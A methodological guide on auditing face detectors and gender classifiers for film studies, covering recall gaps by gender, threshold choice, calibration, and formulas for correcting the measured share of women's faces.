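overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Two boxes match if their overlap is at least 0.5. Suppose an annotator draws a box 100 pixels square and the detector draws one the same size 25 pixels to the right. The boxes share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the overlap is 7,500 ÷ 12,500, or 0.6, and they match. If the detector's box is 40 pixels to the right, the overlap is 6,000 ÷ 14,000, or 0.43, and they don't match.

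In each frame, a program goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident. It pairs each one with the unpaired human-drawn box that it overlaps most, provided the overlap is at least 0.5. Each box can be paired only once, so a large detector box around a kissing couple can be paired with only one face. Unpaired human-drawn boxes count as missed faces, and unpaired detector boxes count as false faces until someone has checked them.

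The instructions for drawing boxes can by themselves make a detector appear to miss more women's faces than men's. Suppose the detector's box is 100 pixels square and runs from forehead to chin. An annotator who includes a woman's long hair might draw a box of 140 by 160 pixels around the same face. The overlap is then 10,000 ÷ 22,400, or 0.45, and the program counts the face as missed even though the detector found it. Annotators should draw from forehead to chin and leave out the hair.

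### Recall and false faces

The team computes the detector's recall separately for women's and men's faces. In an invented audit, annotators label 400 women's faces and 800 men's faces. The detector finds 304 of the women's faces and 690 of the men's, so recall is 76.0% for women and 86.3% for men, a gap of about ten points.

As before, faces marked "cannot tell" belong in neither group, but the team should report how many of them the detector missed, because they may be harder to detect than the rest. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), a test of face detectors on degraded images, suggests that people of unknown gender in its photographs may have had small or partly hidden faces.

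Suppose the detector in the invented audit also drew 26 boxes that matched no labelled face. The team should look at each one. If a box contains a real face that the annotators overlooked, the team adds that face to the human labels. If a box is drawn loosely around a labelled face, the team should count that face as found, because the software will count it too. The remaining boxes are the false faces.

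False faces have no gender, so they don't affect recall for women or men, but they affect the count. If all 26 boxes are false and the classifier labels 18 of them female, the software counts 322 female faces out of 1,020 (31.6%), even if it labels every real face correctly. Without the false faces, it would count 304 out of 994 (30.6%). The team should report false faces as a share of all boxes (here 2.5%) and the share of false faces that the classifier labels female (69%). With only 26 boxes, the 69% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

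### Scores that cannot show a gender gap

Detector benchmarks usually report average precision, which can't be computed separately for women because false detections have no gender. Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) therefore used recall to compare detectors across gender, age and skin tone in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*. Average precision also summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, whereas a film study uses only one.

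Overall recall doesn't show the gap either. It is 82.8% in the invented audit, and it would be the same if the detector missed 17.2% of women's faces and 17.2% of men's. Overall accuracy has the same problem. It also requires a count of the places where the detector correctly drew nothing, and an image has no natural number of such places.

Mazières and colleagues avoided this problem by counting everything outside the detected box as one observation per frame, but they did not split the 137 frames with a missed face by gender. Reviewers labelled 379 of the detected faces female and 572 male. If each of the 137 frames had one missed face and all of those were women's, recall in the sample would be 73% for women and 100% for men. If all were men's, it would be 100% for women and 81% for men. These counts are consistent with either extreme or with no gap, and the frames without any detection,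 which the audit left out, could widen the range.

Ready-made collections of labelled faces are not suitable for this test. Yang and colleagues point out that the people who built them typically ran a face detector over a large pool of images and kept the faces it found. Such a collection leaves out the faces that detector missed, so any similar detector will do well on it.

### Settings that change the gap

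The team should test the detector with exactly the settings it will use on the corpus, because the gap depends on them.

The detector's confidence threshold affects the gap in recall if one gender's faces tend to get lower scores. Suppose 8% of women's faces and 3% of men's score between 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9 would then lower women's recall by five points more than men's. To measure this effect, the team can run the detector once with a very low minimum, save every box with its score, and recompute both recalls at several thresholds from the same human labels. It should choose the threshold on one set of films and report the gap on another, because a threshold chosen to make the gap small will look better on the films used to choose it than on others.

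Many detectors also have a minimum face size, sometimes set by default. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested software that compares faces in police evidence. With the default minimum distance between the eyes, one system failed to find a face in 22% of the images, and the missed faces were mostly small ones in security-camera footage. With a much lower minimum, it failed on 3.3%. Another detector missed 14.9% of the images, and running a different detector on those cut the failures to 3.4%. A film team could also run a second detector on frames where the first finds no face, though this will add false faces.

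Image resolution has a similar effect. If a program shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 before running the detector, a face 60 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide. Bamman and colleagues ran their detectors on each animated frame at three sizes, with and without mirroring, and merged the results. This raised the average precision of a RetinaFace detector trained on photographs from 32.1 to 38.8, but cut its speed from 57.5 images a second to 4. Processing the 12.4 million frames of the 3,776 films would then take about 36 days instead of two and a half. They did not break the scores down by gender, but a larger image should mainly help whichever gender has more small faces.

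For profile views, recall depends as much on what annotators count as a face as on the detector. In an over-the-shoulder shot, one actor shows the camera only an ear and part of a cheek. If annotators box such heads and the detector ignores them, recall falls, and it falls further for the gender that films show from behind more often. A workable rule is to box a head only if at least one eye is visible, or would be if hair or a hand weren't covering it. Annotators can also record whether the head is turned or tilted more than 30 degrees from the camera, the cut-off that Sony's FHIBE benchmark uses (described below), so that the team can compute recall separately for frontal and turned faces.

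### Comparing faces of equal size

Here is the invented audit again, split by face size:

| | Women labelled | Women found | Women's recall | Men labelled | Men found | Men's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large faces | 200 | 188 | 94% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Small faces | 200 | 116 | 58% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All faces | 400 | 304 | 76% | 800 | 690 | 86% |

The gap in recall is one or two points among faces of the same size. Most of the ten-point gap exists because half of the women's faces are small, compared with a quarter of the men's. If both genders had the same mix of sizes, two-thirds large and one-third small, recall would be 82.0% for women and 83.3% for men.

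The detector underrepresents women, who have 400 of the 1,200 real faces (33.3%) but only 30.6% of the faces found. This distorts the count whether the software misses women's faces because of their gender or their size. Dividing the counts by the unadjusted recalls corrects women's share to 33.3%, while dividing by the size-adjusted recalls raises it only to 30.9%.

The adjusted gap helps identify a remedy. In this example, training a detector on more women's faces would help little, but running it at a higher resolution might help a lot.

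Dropping small faces from the study would also make the measured gap nearly disappear. With only large faces, recall for the two genders is 94% and 95%, but the true female share is 25%, compared with 33.3% among all faces. The detector would pass the audit, but the study would measure women's share of close-ups instead of their share of all faces. That may be worth measuring, but the report has to state the minimum face size.

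A team can make the same comparison for blur, lighting and head angle. Published studies differ in how much they control for these conditions, which makes the gaps they report between women and men hard to compare. Moussi and colleagues, for instance, discarded every photograph containing a face that was extremely blurred, heavily hidden or smaller than 0.15% of the image. They also gave each group in their test images the same spread of difficulty. That suited their aim of isolating the effect of ethnicity and sex on the detector, but a film study has to count the difficult faces as well.

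### What studies have found

Several recent tests found that detectors do better on women. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, introduced FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The people in it consented to its use for testing AI and stated their own pronouns. The Sony researchers ran two common detectors on FHIBE and on two older collections, COCO (everyday scenes) and WIDER FACE (mostly public events, with many crowds). The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives these results:

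| Images | Detector | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | MTCNN | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| FHIBE | RetinaFace | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| WIDER FACE | MTCNN | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| WIDER FACE | RetinaFace | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| COCO | MTCNN | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| COCO | RetinaFace | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The figures are recall averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The stricter thresholds reject boxes that a film study would accept, so a score of 0.44 does not mean that the detector missed 56% of the faces. Recall is higher for women than for men in all six rows, by one to eight points.

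Xiang and colleagues then used regressions and decision trees to look for the causes. For RetinaFace, one significant factor was a lack of visible hair. Men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect. Fewer women lacked visible hair, and those who did usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. A film team could check this by recording baldness and headwear.

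Moussi and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the same direction with YOLOv5, a detector they trained and tested on photographs from WIDER FACE. Recall was 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65. One person labelled all the photographs. The level of recall is also doubtful, because the paper's results by ethnic group are all above 0.8, and the two sets of results cannot both describe the same faces.

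Moussi and colleagues summarise the gap as the standard deviation of recall between groups, which for two groups is half the difference. This score is never negative, so it does not show which gender the detector misses more often. It can also improve when the detector gets worse. When they left women's faces out of the training data, the score fell from 0.015 to 0.007, even though recall for women dropped to 0.745 and recall for men hardly changed.

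*Bias and Fairness in Face Detection* (Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result. It tested five leading detectors on 550,000 video frames from Casual Conversations, a Facebook dataset of people who gave their own age and gender. All five had a high risk of missing women's faces. But the frames show only about 365 people, so a few dozen women who were hard to detect could have shifted the result, and the number of frames is a poor guide to its precision.

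*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, the 2022 study that found a bias against masculine-looking people in 19 of 24 comparisons, also used Casual Conversations. Dooley and colleagues tested six detectors, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on more than five million images, most of which they made by adding blur, noise, simulated snow and similar effects to 66,662 photographs and video frames. They had no hand-drawn face boxes, so they treated each detector's output on the clean image as correct and measured how much the output changed on the degraded copies.

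This measures stability, which can differ from recall. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 women's faces and 90 of 100 men's in clean images, and 63 and 81 of the same faces after blurring. It kept 90% of each, so a stability test finds no gap, although the detector missed three times as many women as men in the clean images. The gaps in stability were also small where the team's earlier 2021 version gives figures. On one set of photographs, the error was 18.8% for feminine-looking people and 19.8% for masculine-looking ones, and on another it was about 9% for both. Dooley and colleagues suggest that detectors may have been more stable on women because hair makes the head take up more of the image, but they had no data to test this.

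The same detector can also miss women more often on one set of images and men more often on another. Xiang and colleagues report in their supplement tests of DETR, which detects whole people instead of faces. Its average recall was two points lower for women than for men on COCO, but six points higher on MIAP, the set of Open Images photographs that Schumann and colleagues relabelled.

None of these tests used feature films, so a film team cannot rely on their results, but the sizes of the gaps can help it plan its own test. Distinguishing a recall of 80% from one of 83% takes about 2,600 faces per gender, by the formula for comparing two groups. If the true female share is 35%, a gap of that size would change the measured share by less than one percentage point. With men's recall at 80%, women's would have to be about 73% to change the measured share by two points. A team with a tolerance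 of two points can therefore use a smaller sample, as long as it is large enough to rule out that gap of about seven points and leave part of the tolerance for the classifier's errors.

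## Testing whether gender is assigned equally well to women and men

To test the gender classifier, the team compares its label with the human label for each detected face that people could label female or male.

Nobody can know before testing which gender a classifier will identify less accurately. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* describes classifiers trained on eight sets of photographs, each with equal numbers of women and men. Six of the classifiers were more accurate on men, and two were substantially more accurate on women. Pew warns that a model that is right on 60% of women and 93% of men could be presented as 76% accurate.

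### Precision and recall in the film audit

In their audit of 3,776 films, Mazières and colleagues sampled equal numbers of faces that the classifier had labeled female and male. Reviewers could determine the gender of 951 of these faces. The classifier had labeled 466 of them female, 304 correctly, and 485 male, 410 correctly.

These counts give three different comparisons of women and men (the ± figures are 95% intervals, in percentage points):

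| Measure | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the label | 65.2% ± 4.3 | 84.5% ± 3.2 | −19.3 ± 5.4 |
| Recall in the audit sample | 80.2% ± 3.5 | 71.7% ± 2.6 | +8.5 ± 2.9 |
| Recall, re-weighted to the films | 72.1% ± 4.4 | 79.9% ± 2.1 | −7.8 ± 3.6 |

In the sample, the classifier labelled 304 of 379 women's faces and 410 of 572 men's faces correctly, so it seems to do better on women. But the researchers chose the sample so that about half of its labels were female. In the films, the share of female labels was probably about 38%, an estimate derived from the corrected average that Mazières and colleagues report.

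When the results are re-weighted to that share, the classifier correctly identifies about 72% of women and 80% of men, as calculated earlier.

The gap reverses because the faces labelled female include both the women the classifier got right and the men it got wrong. A sample with too many female labels therefore overrepresents both groups, which makes recall look too high for women and too low for men. At the measured precision, recall would be about 76% for both genders if the classifier labelled 43% of the films' faces female.

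The gap is sensitive to the assumed share, falling from 11 points at 36% to 5 points at 40%. A team auditing its own films can count the labels in its output instead of assuming a share.

A random sample of faces needs no re-weighting. Hong and colleagues drew one from their cable news programmes and found a precision of 97.2% for both labels, but a recall of 93.8% for women and 98.8% for men. If they had sampled equal numbers of faces that the classifier labelled female and male, and not re-weighted them, they would have measured a recall of 97.2% for both and missed the five-point gap.

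Precision measures how often a label is correct, and about one in three faces labelled female in these films is a man's. Re-weighted recall measures how often the classifier correctly labels the women and men in the films, and the error rates e_F and e_M in the formula for the measured share come from it. Unweighted recall describes only the 951 faces in the sample, so a report should not present it as the classifier's performance on the films.

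### Whether the gap is small enough

Another thousand frames would have given a slightly different gap in error rates between women and men. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites research in which conclusions about fairness reversed because of ordinary sampling variation, so a team should report a confidence interval with every gap.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* warns against reading an interval that includes zero as proof of no difference. Many researchers check only whether zero is included, and in a small audit it usually is. For instance, if the 50 images that Gupta and Brown checked had the same mix as the full set, only about 12 showed women. Even if DeepFace had labelled all 12 correctly, its true error rate on women could have been as high as 22%.

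Even a small sample can reveal a large gap. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* compared DeepFace with human consensus on 103 generated faces. The two agreed on 71.0% of the women and 95.3% of the men, a gap of 24 points. Overall agreement was 86.1%, which implies that only about 39 of the faces were women's, so the gap is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The paper treated the 86.1% as support for its human labels.

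In a very large audit the problem is the opposite, because the interval will exclude zero even when the gap is trivial. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) therefore recommends equivalence testing, the reversed test mentioned earlier, which starts by assuming that the gap is too large. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes for psychologists. It takes three steps:

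1. Before the audit, write down the largest acceptable error in each direction, for example two points too high or too low.
2. Estimate the error and its 90% interval. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of being wrong.)
3. Accept the model only if the whole interval lies between the two limits.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a similar check on software that reviews requests for medical treatment. The software's developers checked whether the interval estimated for each difference in error rates between patient groups fell within a range they had set beforehand.

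In a film study, the error to test is the one in the female face share, since a classifier with equal recall can still miscount women. In a random sample of detected faces, the classifier's part of that error is

error = (men's faces labelled female − women's faces labelled male) ÷ all labelled faces

For the cable news classifier, this is (51 − 118) ÷ 6,000, or −1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to −0.8. The interval excludes zero, but it lies within a tolerance of two points, so the classifier passes.

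The classifier in the film audit overstated the share by 3.6 points before correction, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 5.8. It fails the same test, but the audit has not shown that the error exceeds two points either, because the interval starts below two. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats declaring a violation as a separate decision that needs its own strong evidence, because a false accusation also does harm. By that standard, the result is inconclusive. If the true error is 3.6 points, the team would need about 3,900 labelled faces for an 80% chance of showing that it is above two.

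Both calculations cover only the classifier, so its interval has to fit within whatever tolerance the detector's error leaves.

### Errors by age, skin tone, hair, face size and decade

An average over all women can hide a group on which the classifier mostly fails. On the FairFace photographs, the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers that Krishnan used for comparison ranged from 54.7% on Black women to 92.5% on East Asian women. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, InsightFace correctly labelled 9.5% of the "unhappy" Black women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 1.0% of those generated by the newer version 3.5.

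Differences in hairstyle can explain part of a classifier's accuracy gap between skin tones. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examined the errors of IBM's classifier on a version of the "Gender Shades" portraits. Among darker-skinned women, the classifier correctly labelled 92% of those with long hair and 75% of those with short hair, and 29 of the 33 it got wrong had short hair. Short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned ones (46%). If it had been equally common in both groups, at 46%, the classifier's accuracy on darker-skinned women would have been about 84% instead of 80%.

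Hair does not explain everything, because the same study found unequal performance even in a classifier that had no information about hair. However, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) reports that the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which linked errors to hair and age, found no bias from skin colour. A film team that records both skin tone and hair length can compare error rates across skin tones among women with similar hair. It should still report the unadjusted gap, since the classifier miscounts darker-skinned actresses whatever the reason.

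Gender classifiers tend to mislabel young males and old females. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested Amazon Rekognition and ClarifAI on 400 portraits, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Both services correctly labelled 85% of the males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Rekognition) and 97% (ClarifAI) of the other males. Every male with Down syndrome whom they mislabelled was a child or adolescent, while the females with Down syndrome whom ClarifAI mislabelled were old. Each group had only 100 portraits, so these patterns are based on few errors. But they match an earlier test on 12,964 faces, described in *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012), in which the classifier mislabelled a disproportionate number of elderly women and young men. A classifier with this pattern would overcount women in films about schoolboys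 and undercount them in films about old age.

Face size can also affect whether a classifier is more accurate on women or men. In *Class Representative Autoencoder for Low Resolution Multi-Spectral Gender Classification* (2018), a classifier built for tiny images was significantly more accurate on women than on men when the faces were 24 by 24 pixels. Two commercial products, Face++ and Luxand, could not process any face at one of the low resolutions. A film team can group faces by the width of the face box in pixels, choosing the cut-offs before anyone sees the results. It should also list the faces the classifier did not label, since leaving them out makes the error rate for small faces look too low.

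To compare decades, the team should use recall rather than precision, because precision depends on women's share of faces. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of each gender in every decade. If women's share of faces rises from 25% to 45%, the precision of its female labels rises from 75% to 88%, although the classifier has not improved. Equal precision can also hide a gap in recall between women and men. If 22% of female labels and 22% of male labels were wrong for 2014 to 2019 in the film audit, the classifier's recall in frames with one face was about 70% for women and 84% for men.

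Some groups are too small for any test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out how extreme a group's results must be, at a given size, before a test can show bias. The same reasoning applies to error rates. If a classifier mislabels 10% of all women, this is how many errors a smaller group must have before a one-sided test at the 5% level can show that it does worse:

| Women's faces in the group | Errors needed | Error rate needed |
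|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 100 | 16 | 16% |

If a group has only one face in the sample, even an error on that face doesn't show that the classifier does worse on the group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group unresolved and reporting its size, its raw gap with an interval, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, it suggests looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses. A film team might find that its classifier relies on hair length, which would be a reason to distrust its labels for women with cropped hair even if the sample contains only four.

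### Where to set the threshold

Moving the threshold at which a score becomes a "female" label raises recall for one gender and lowers it for the other. The table shows an invented audit of 1,000 faces, 350 of them women's, so the true share is 35%:

| Threshold | Women labelled female | Men labelled female | Women's recall | Men's recall | Measured female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 325 | 98 | 92.9% | 84.9% | 42.3% |
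| 0.4 | 313 | 72 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 301 | 52 | 86.0% | 92.0% | 35.3% |
| 0.7 | 266 | 20 | 76.0% | 96.9% | 28.6% |

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier mislabels women and men at almost the same rate but overstates women's share by 3.5 points. At 0.5, it gets the share nearly right but mislabels 14% of women and 8% of men.

The best threshold depends on the study. If the study reports one overall percentage, a threshold that makes the two kinds of error cancel is useful, but they will stop cancelling in films with a different share of women. A study that compares the lighting or framing of women and men needs similar recall for both, because it analyses the faces themselves. Either way, the team should choose the threshold on one set of films and report the error rates on another, as with the detector.

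A confidence cut-off is a different kind of threshold, because it discards uncertain faces instead of labelling them. Rondina and colleagues followed Amazon's advice to check confidence and looked at predictions with a score of at least 99%. The table gives the share of all portraits that each service labelled correctly with that confidence:

| Portraits | Rekognition, female | Rekognition, male | ClarifAI, female | ClarifAI, male |
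|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Down syndrome | 95% | 66% | 83% | 60% |
| Other people | 93% | 90% | 89% | 75% |

These figures cannot be the accuracy of the confident predictions alone, although the paper describes them that way. Only about 5% of the predictions for males with Down syndrome were both wrong and at least 99% confident, so accuracy among the confident ones must have been above 90%. Most of the remaining 34% and 40% were therefore faces classified with less than 99% confidence.

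Each group contained equal numbers of females and males. If a researcher had counted only the correct, confident labels, the female share would have been 54% among people without Down syndrome with ClarifAI's labels, and 59% among people with Down syndrome with Rekognition's.

Confidence cut-offs cause the same problem outside images. *On-Screen Inertia* discarded names for which its software's confidence was 0.5 or lower, and acknowledges that this probably removed people from racial minorities more often. That would make minority actors look rarer than they are, so the paper's estimates of their underrepresentation are more likely to be too high, although it calls them conservative. A film team that uses a cut-off should label a sample of the discarded faces and report how many are women's.

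### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, people should label as female 80% of the faces that it gives a female score of 0.8. Some tools do not produce such a score. INA's toolbox outputs a raw number, such as 8.4 for a face labelled male in its documentation's example, so a team has to use labelled faces to work out what each value means. If the toolbox tracks faces, it also gives a label based on the average score over the track. The audit should test whichever label the study will count.

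To check calibration, the team sorts the faces into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its faces that people labelled female. This takes many labels, because with 100 faces in a bin, the 95% confidence interval around a share of 80% is about ±8 points.

A well-calibrated classifier can still mislabel women more often than men. Suppose a corpus has 2,000 faces, 700 of them women's. The classifier gives 500 faces a score of 0.8 and 1,500 faces a score of 0.2, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. Then 400 of the 500 faces are women's, and so are 300 of the 1,500. With a threshold of 0.5, 80% of the female labels and 80% of the male labels are correct. But only 57% of the women (400 of 700) are labelled correctly, compared with 92% of the men (1,200 of 1,300). The estimated female share is 25%, while the true share is 35%.

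The measured error therefore depends on how a researcher groups the faces. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of language models, compares two measures of calibration error. One groups cases by predicted gender and would show no error in the example above. The other groups them by true gender, which makes it sensitive to recall, and would show a large error. For films, grouping by predicted gender shows whether the classifier's confidence is as reliable for faces it labels female as for those it labels male. The confusion matrix already gives recall for each gender.

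Calibration also depends on the share of women among the faces. Suppose a developer calibrated the scores on photographs with equal numbers of women and men, so that of every 100 faces with a score of 0.8, 80 are women's and 20 are men's. In a corpus where 35% of the faces are women's, women are 0.7 times as common as in the photographs and men 1.3 times as common. Even if the images were otherwise alike, 56 women would receive a score of 0.8 for every 26 men, so only 68% of the faces with that score would be women's.

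Good overall calibration can also hide errors within groups. The evidence comes from face comparison, in which software estimates whether two images show the same person. In *FairCal* (2021), scores were well calibrated overall but too low for White faces, on which the system was more accurate than average. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* also found that scores were too low for White faces, and that they were too high for Indian and Black faces.

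In a film study, calibration is most likely to differ between decades. Labels with a score of 0.8 might be right 90% of the time on recent films and 65% of the time on grainy ones from the 1980s, and a calibration check on the pooled films would show neither figure. A team that plans to use the scores for anything beyond assigning the label should check them separately for each period.

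## Correcting the counts or changing the method

A team that has measured its classifier's errors can use them to correct its estimate of the share of female faces. One correction formula uses precision and another uses recall. They give nearly the same answer for a whole corpus, but for a single film they can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

### Two formulas

Mazières and colleagues used precision. In their audit, reviewers agreed with 65.2% of the female labels and 84.5% of the male labels. They therefore counted each female label as 0.652 of a woman's face and each male label as 0.155 of one. If the classifier labels 380 of 1,000 faces female, this gives 380 × 0.652 + 620 × 0.155 = 344 women's faces, or 34.4%. With λ for the precision of male labels and λ′ for the precision of female labels, the precision correction is

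corrected share = (1 − λ) + (λ + λ′ − 1) × raw share

This correction is right if the labels are correct as often in the films as in the audit. An audit meets that condition if it draws its faces at random from the same films, separately for each label.

The recall correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It reverses the formula that gives the measured share from the true one. If t is women's recall and f is the share of men's faces that the classifier labels female, the raw share is f + (t − f) × true share, so

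corrected share = (raw share − f) ÷ (t − f)

In the film audit, t was about 72.4% and f about 20.3%, so a raw share of 38% becomes 17.7 ÷ 52.1, or 34.0%.

The recall correction is right if the classifier recognises women and men at the same rates in the films as in the audit, even if women's share of the faces differs. Precision changes with that share, so a precision measured on one set of films is unsafe to use on another. Recall measured on one set applies to another if the pictures are similar, though they may not be, for the many reasons given in earlier sections.

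Both formulas correct only for the classifier's errors. To also correct for faces the detector missed, the team divides each gender's corrected count by the detector's recall for that gender. If women's corrected share is 34% and the detector finds 80% of women's faces and 88% of men's, women's share of all real faces is (34 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (34 ÷ 0.80 + 66 ÷ 0.88), or 36.2%.

### What happens to single films

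Mazières and colleagues published only the precision correction. The table applies both formulas to their audit results, using the pooled error rates for all years:

| Raw share | Precision correction | Recall correction |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 24.4% | −4.4% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 9.0% |
| 38% | 34.4% | 34.0% |
| 55% | 42.8% | 66.6% |
| 80% | 55.3% | 115% |

The formulas agree near 38% because t and f were calculated from the precision at roughly that share, which is the raw share for the whole corpus. They diverge quickly away from it. The precision correction only returns shares between 15.5%, for a film with no female labels, and 65.2%, for a film with only female labels, so it halves every difference between films. The recall correction nearly doubles every difference and can return impossible shares.

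Suppose two films have 1,000 detected faces each, and the classifier labels 255 faces female in both. Film A has 100 women's faces, and the classifier makes errors at its usual rates, so it labels 72 of them and 183 men's faces female. Film B has 280 women's faces, and the classifier labels 180 of them and 75 men's faces female. The precision correction estimates that 28% of the faces in both films are women's, which is right for B but almost three times the true share for A. The recall correction estimates 10% for both, which is right for A but far too low for B. Telling the two cases apart requires hand-labelled faces from each film.

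Mazières and colleagues, for example, report a corrected share of 68% for *Bad Moms* (2016), the highest of their 3,776 films. If about 22% of each kind of label were wrong in that period, the raw share was about 82%. Applying the recall correction to that share, with recall estimated for the same period, gives about 120%. The classifier must have recognised women in this film more reliably than in the average film of its period, so the average recall does not apply to it.

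Compression can also affect findings about how much films vary. Mazières and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the share across films rose from 5.1 points in 1985 to 1998 to 7.6 in 2014 to 2019, and suggested that films had become more diverse in how much they showed women. But the precision correction shrinks differences more when the classifier is less accurate, as it was on the older films. If about 69% of the labels were right for 1985 to 1998 and 78% for the newest films, the correction alone could account for the whole increase.

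A correction with constant factors at least preserves the order of films and genres. Mazières and colleagues ranked the ten most frequent genres by female face share and by the proportion of films that pass the Bechdel test, and the two rankings were nearly the same (a rank correlation above 0.93). Since volunteers rate films for the Bechdel test without a classifier, this is some evidence that the differences between genres are real, though it doesn't show that their measured sizes are correct.

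### Why each period needs its own factors

The classifier overcounted women more in older films, so Mazières and colleagues measured λ and λ′ separately for each of their four periods. In a rough reconstruction, women's corrected share of 44.9% for 2014 to 2019 implies a raw share of about 41%. The raw share for all the films was about 38%, so the three earlier periods must have averaged about 37%.

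| | Three earlier periods | 2014 to 2019 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 37% | 41% | 4 points |
| Corrected with pooled factors | 34% | 36% | 2 points |
| Corrected with period factors | 31% | 45% | 14 points |

Most of the rise therefore comes from the correction factors, not the counts. With a single pair of factors for all years, the study would have reported almost no change. This reconstruction depends on what the researchers meant by calling the newest period's errors symmetric. If they meant that equal numbers of women's and men's faces got the wrong label, the raw share for that period was already 45%, and the correction accounted for about five of the 14 points.

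Either way, the size of the trend depends heavily on a few hundred hand-labelled frames per period. Researchers who correct a trend should publish the raw shares and correction factors for each period, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the raw shares and how much from the correction.

### How uncertain a corrected share is

The corpus may contain ten million faces, but the correction factors come from about a thousand, so a corrected share is only as precise as the audit. If r is the raw share, the 95% interval after a precision correction is about

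±1.96 × √[r² × λ′(1 − λ′) ÷ n_F + (1 − r)² × λ(1 − λ) ÷ n_M]

where n_F and n_M are the numbers of audited faces labelled female and male. For the film audit, with 466 and 485 such faces, this gives ±2.6 points around the overall share of 34.5%. More films would not narrow it.

With about 120 faces for each label in each period, the interval is about ±5 points for a single period and about ±7 for the change between two periods. The reported 18-point rise from the first period to the last could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 25 points. That is enough to conclude that women's share rose, but not that films have nearly reached parity, since the reported 44.9% could be as low as 40%.

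Mazières and colleagues argued that the correction is reliable because the classifier's male labels are accurate, which gives the female count a reliable reference point. High precision helps because a rate near 100% varies less from sample to sample. But the correction would also work with two mediocre labels if the audit measured their precision well. Even with an accurate label, it would fail if the audit sample did not represent the films.

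A correction works only on totals. Counting a face as 0.65 of a woman makes sense in a sum, but not when asking whether women's faces appear lower in the frame than men's. Mazières and colleagues judged that applying the correction to face positions would be laborious, so they used the uncorrected labels for that analysis.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few human labels with many predictions. It produces valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that made the predictions, and the intervals get narrower as the predictions get better. For the female share of detected faces, the method has three steps:

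1. Compute the software's share over the whole corpus, for example 38.3%.
2. In a random sample of faces, subtract the human share from the software's share. If the classifier has labelled 133 men's faces female and 95 women's faces male in a sample of 1,000, it has overcounted women by 3.8 points.
3. Subtract this difference from the corpus figure, which gives 34.5%.

The interval depends on how much the two sets of labels differ from face to face. The method needs a random sample of the corpus, or weights that correct for an uneven sample.

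Poor predictions can make the interval slightly wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For a female or male label and a very large corpus, the best weight is λ + λ′ − 1, which gives the same result as the precision correction. This weight is about 0.5 for the film audit's classifier and 0.94 for the cable news study's.

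The table gives the 95% intervals that each method would produce from 1,000 randomly chosen faces, calculated from the error rates in those two studies and treating the faces as independent:

| Method | Film classifier | Cable news classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | ±3.0 | ±1.0 |
| Precision correction | ±2.5 | ±1.0 |
| Recall correction | ±5.0 | ±1.1 |

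Ten million predictions help about as much as 350 extra human labels for the film classifier and about 7,000 for the cable news classifier. The recall correction does worst with the film classifier because it divides by t − f, which is only 0.52 for that classifier, so any error in the audit's estimates nearly doubles.

The same approach can correct the detector and the classifier together. Annotators label every face in a random sample of frames, and the team compares the annotators' counts with the software's in each frame. Suppose the software finds 0.31 female and 0.49 male faces per frame across the corpus, a female share of 38.8%. In the sampled frames, annotators count 0.02 more female faces and 0.10 more male faces per frame than the software. The corrected counts are 0.33 and 0.59, which lowers the female share to 35.9%.

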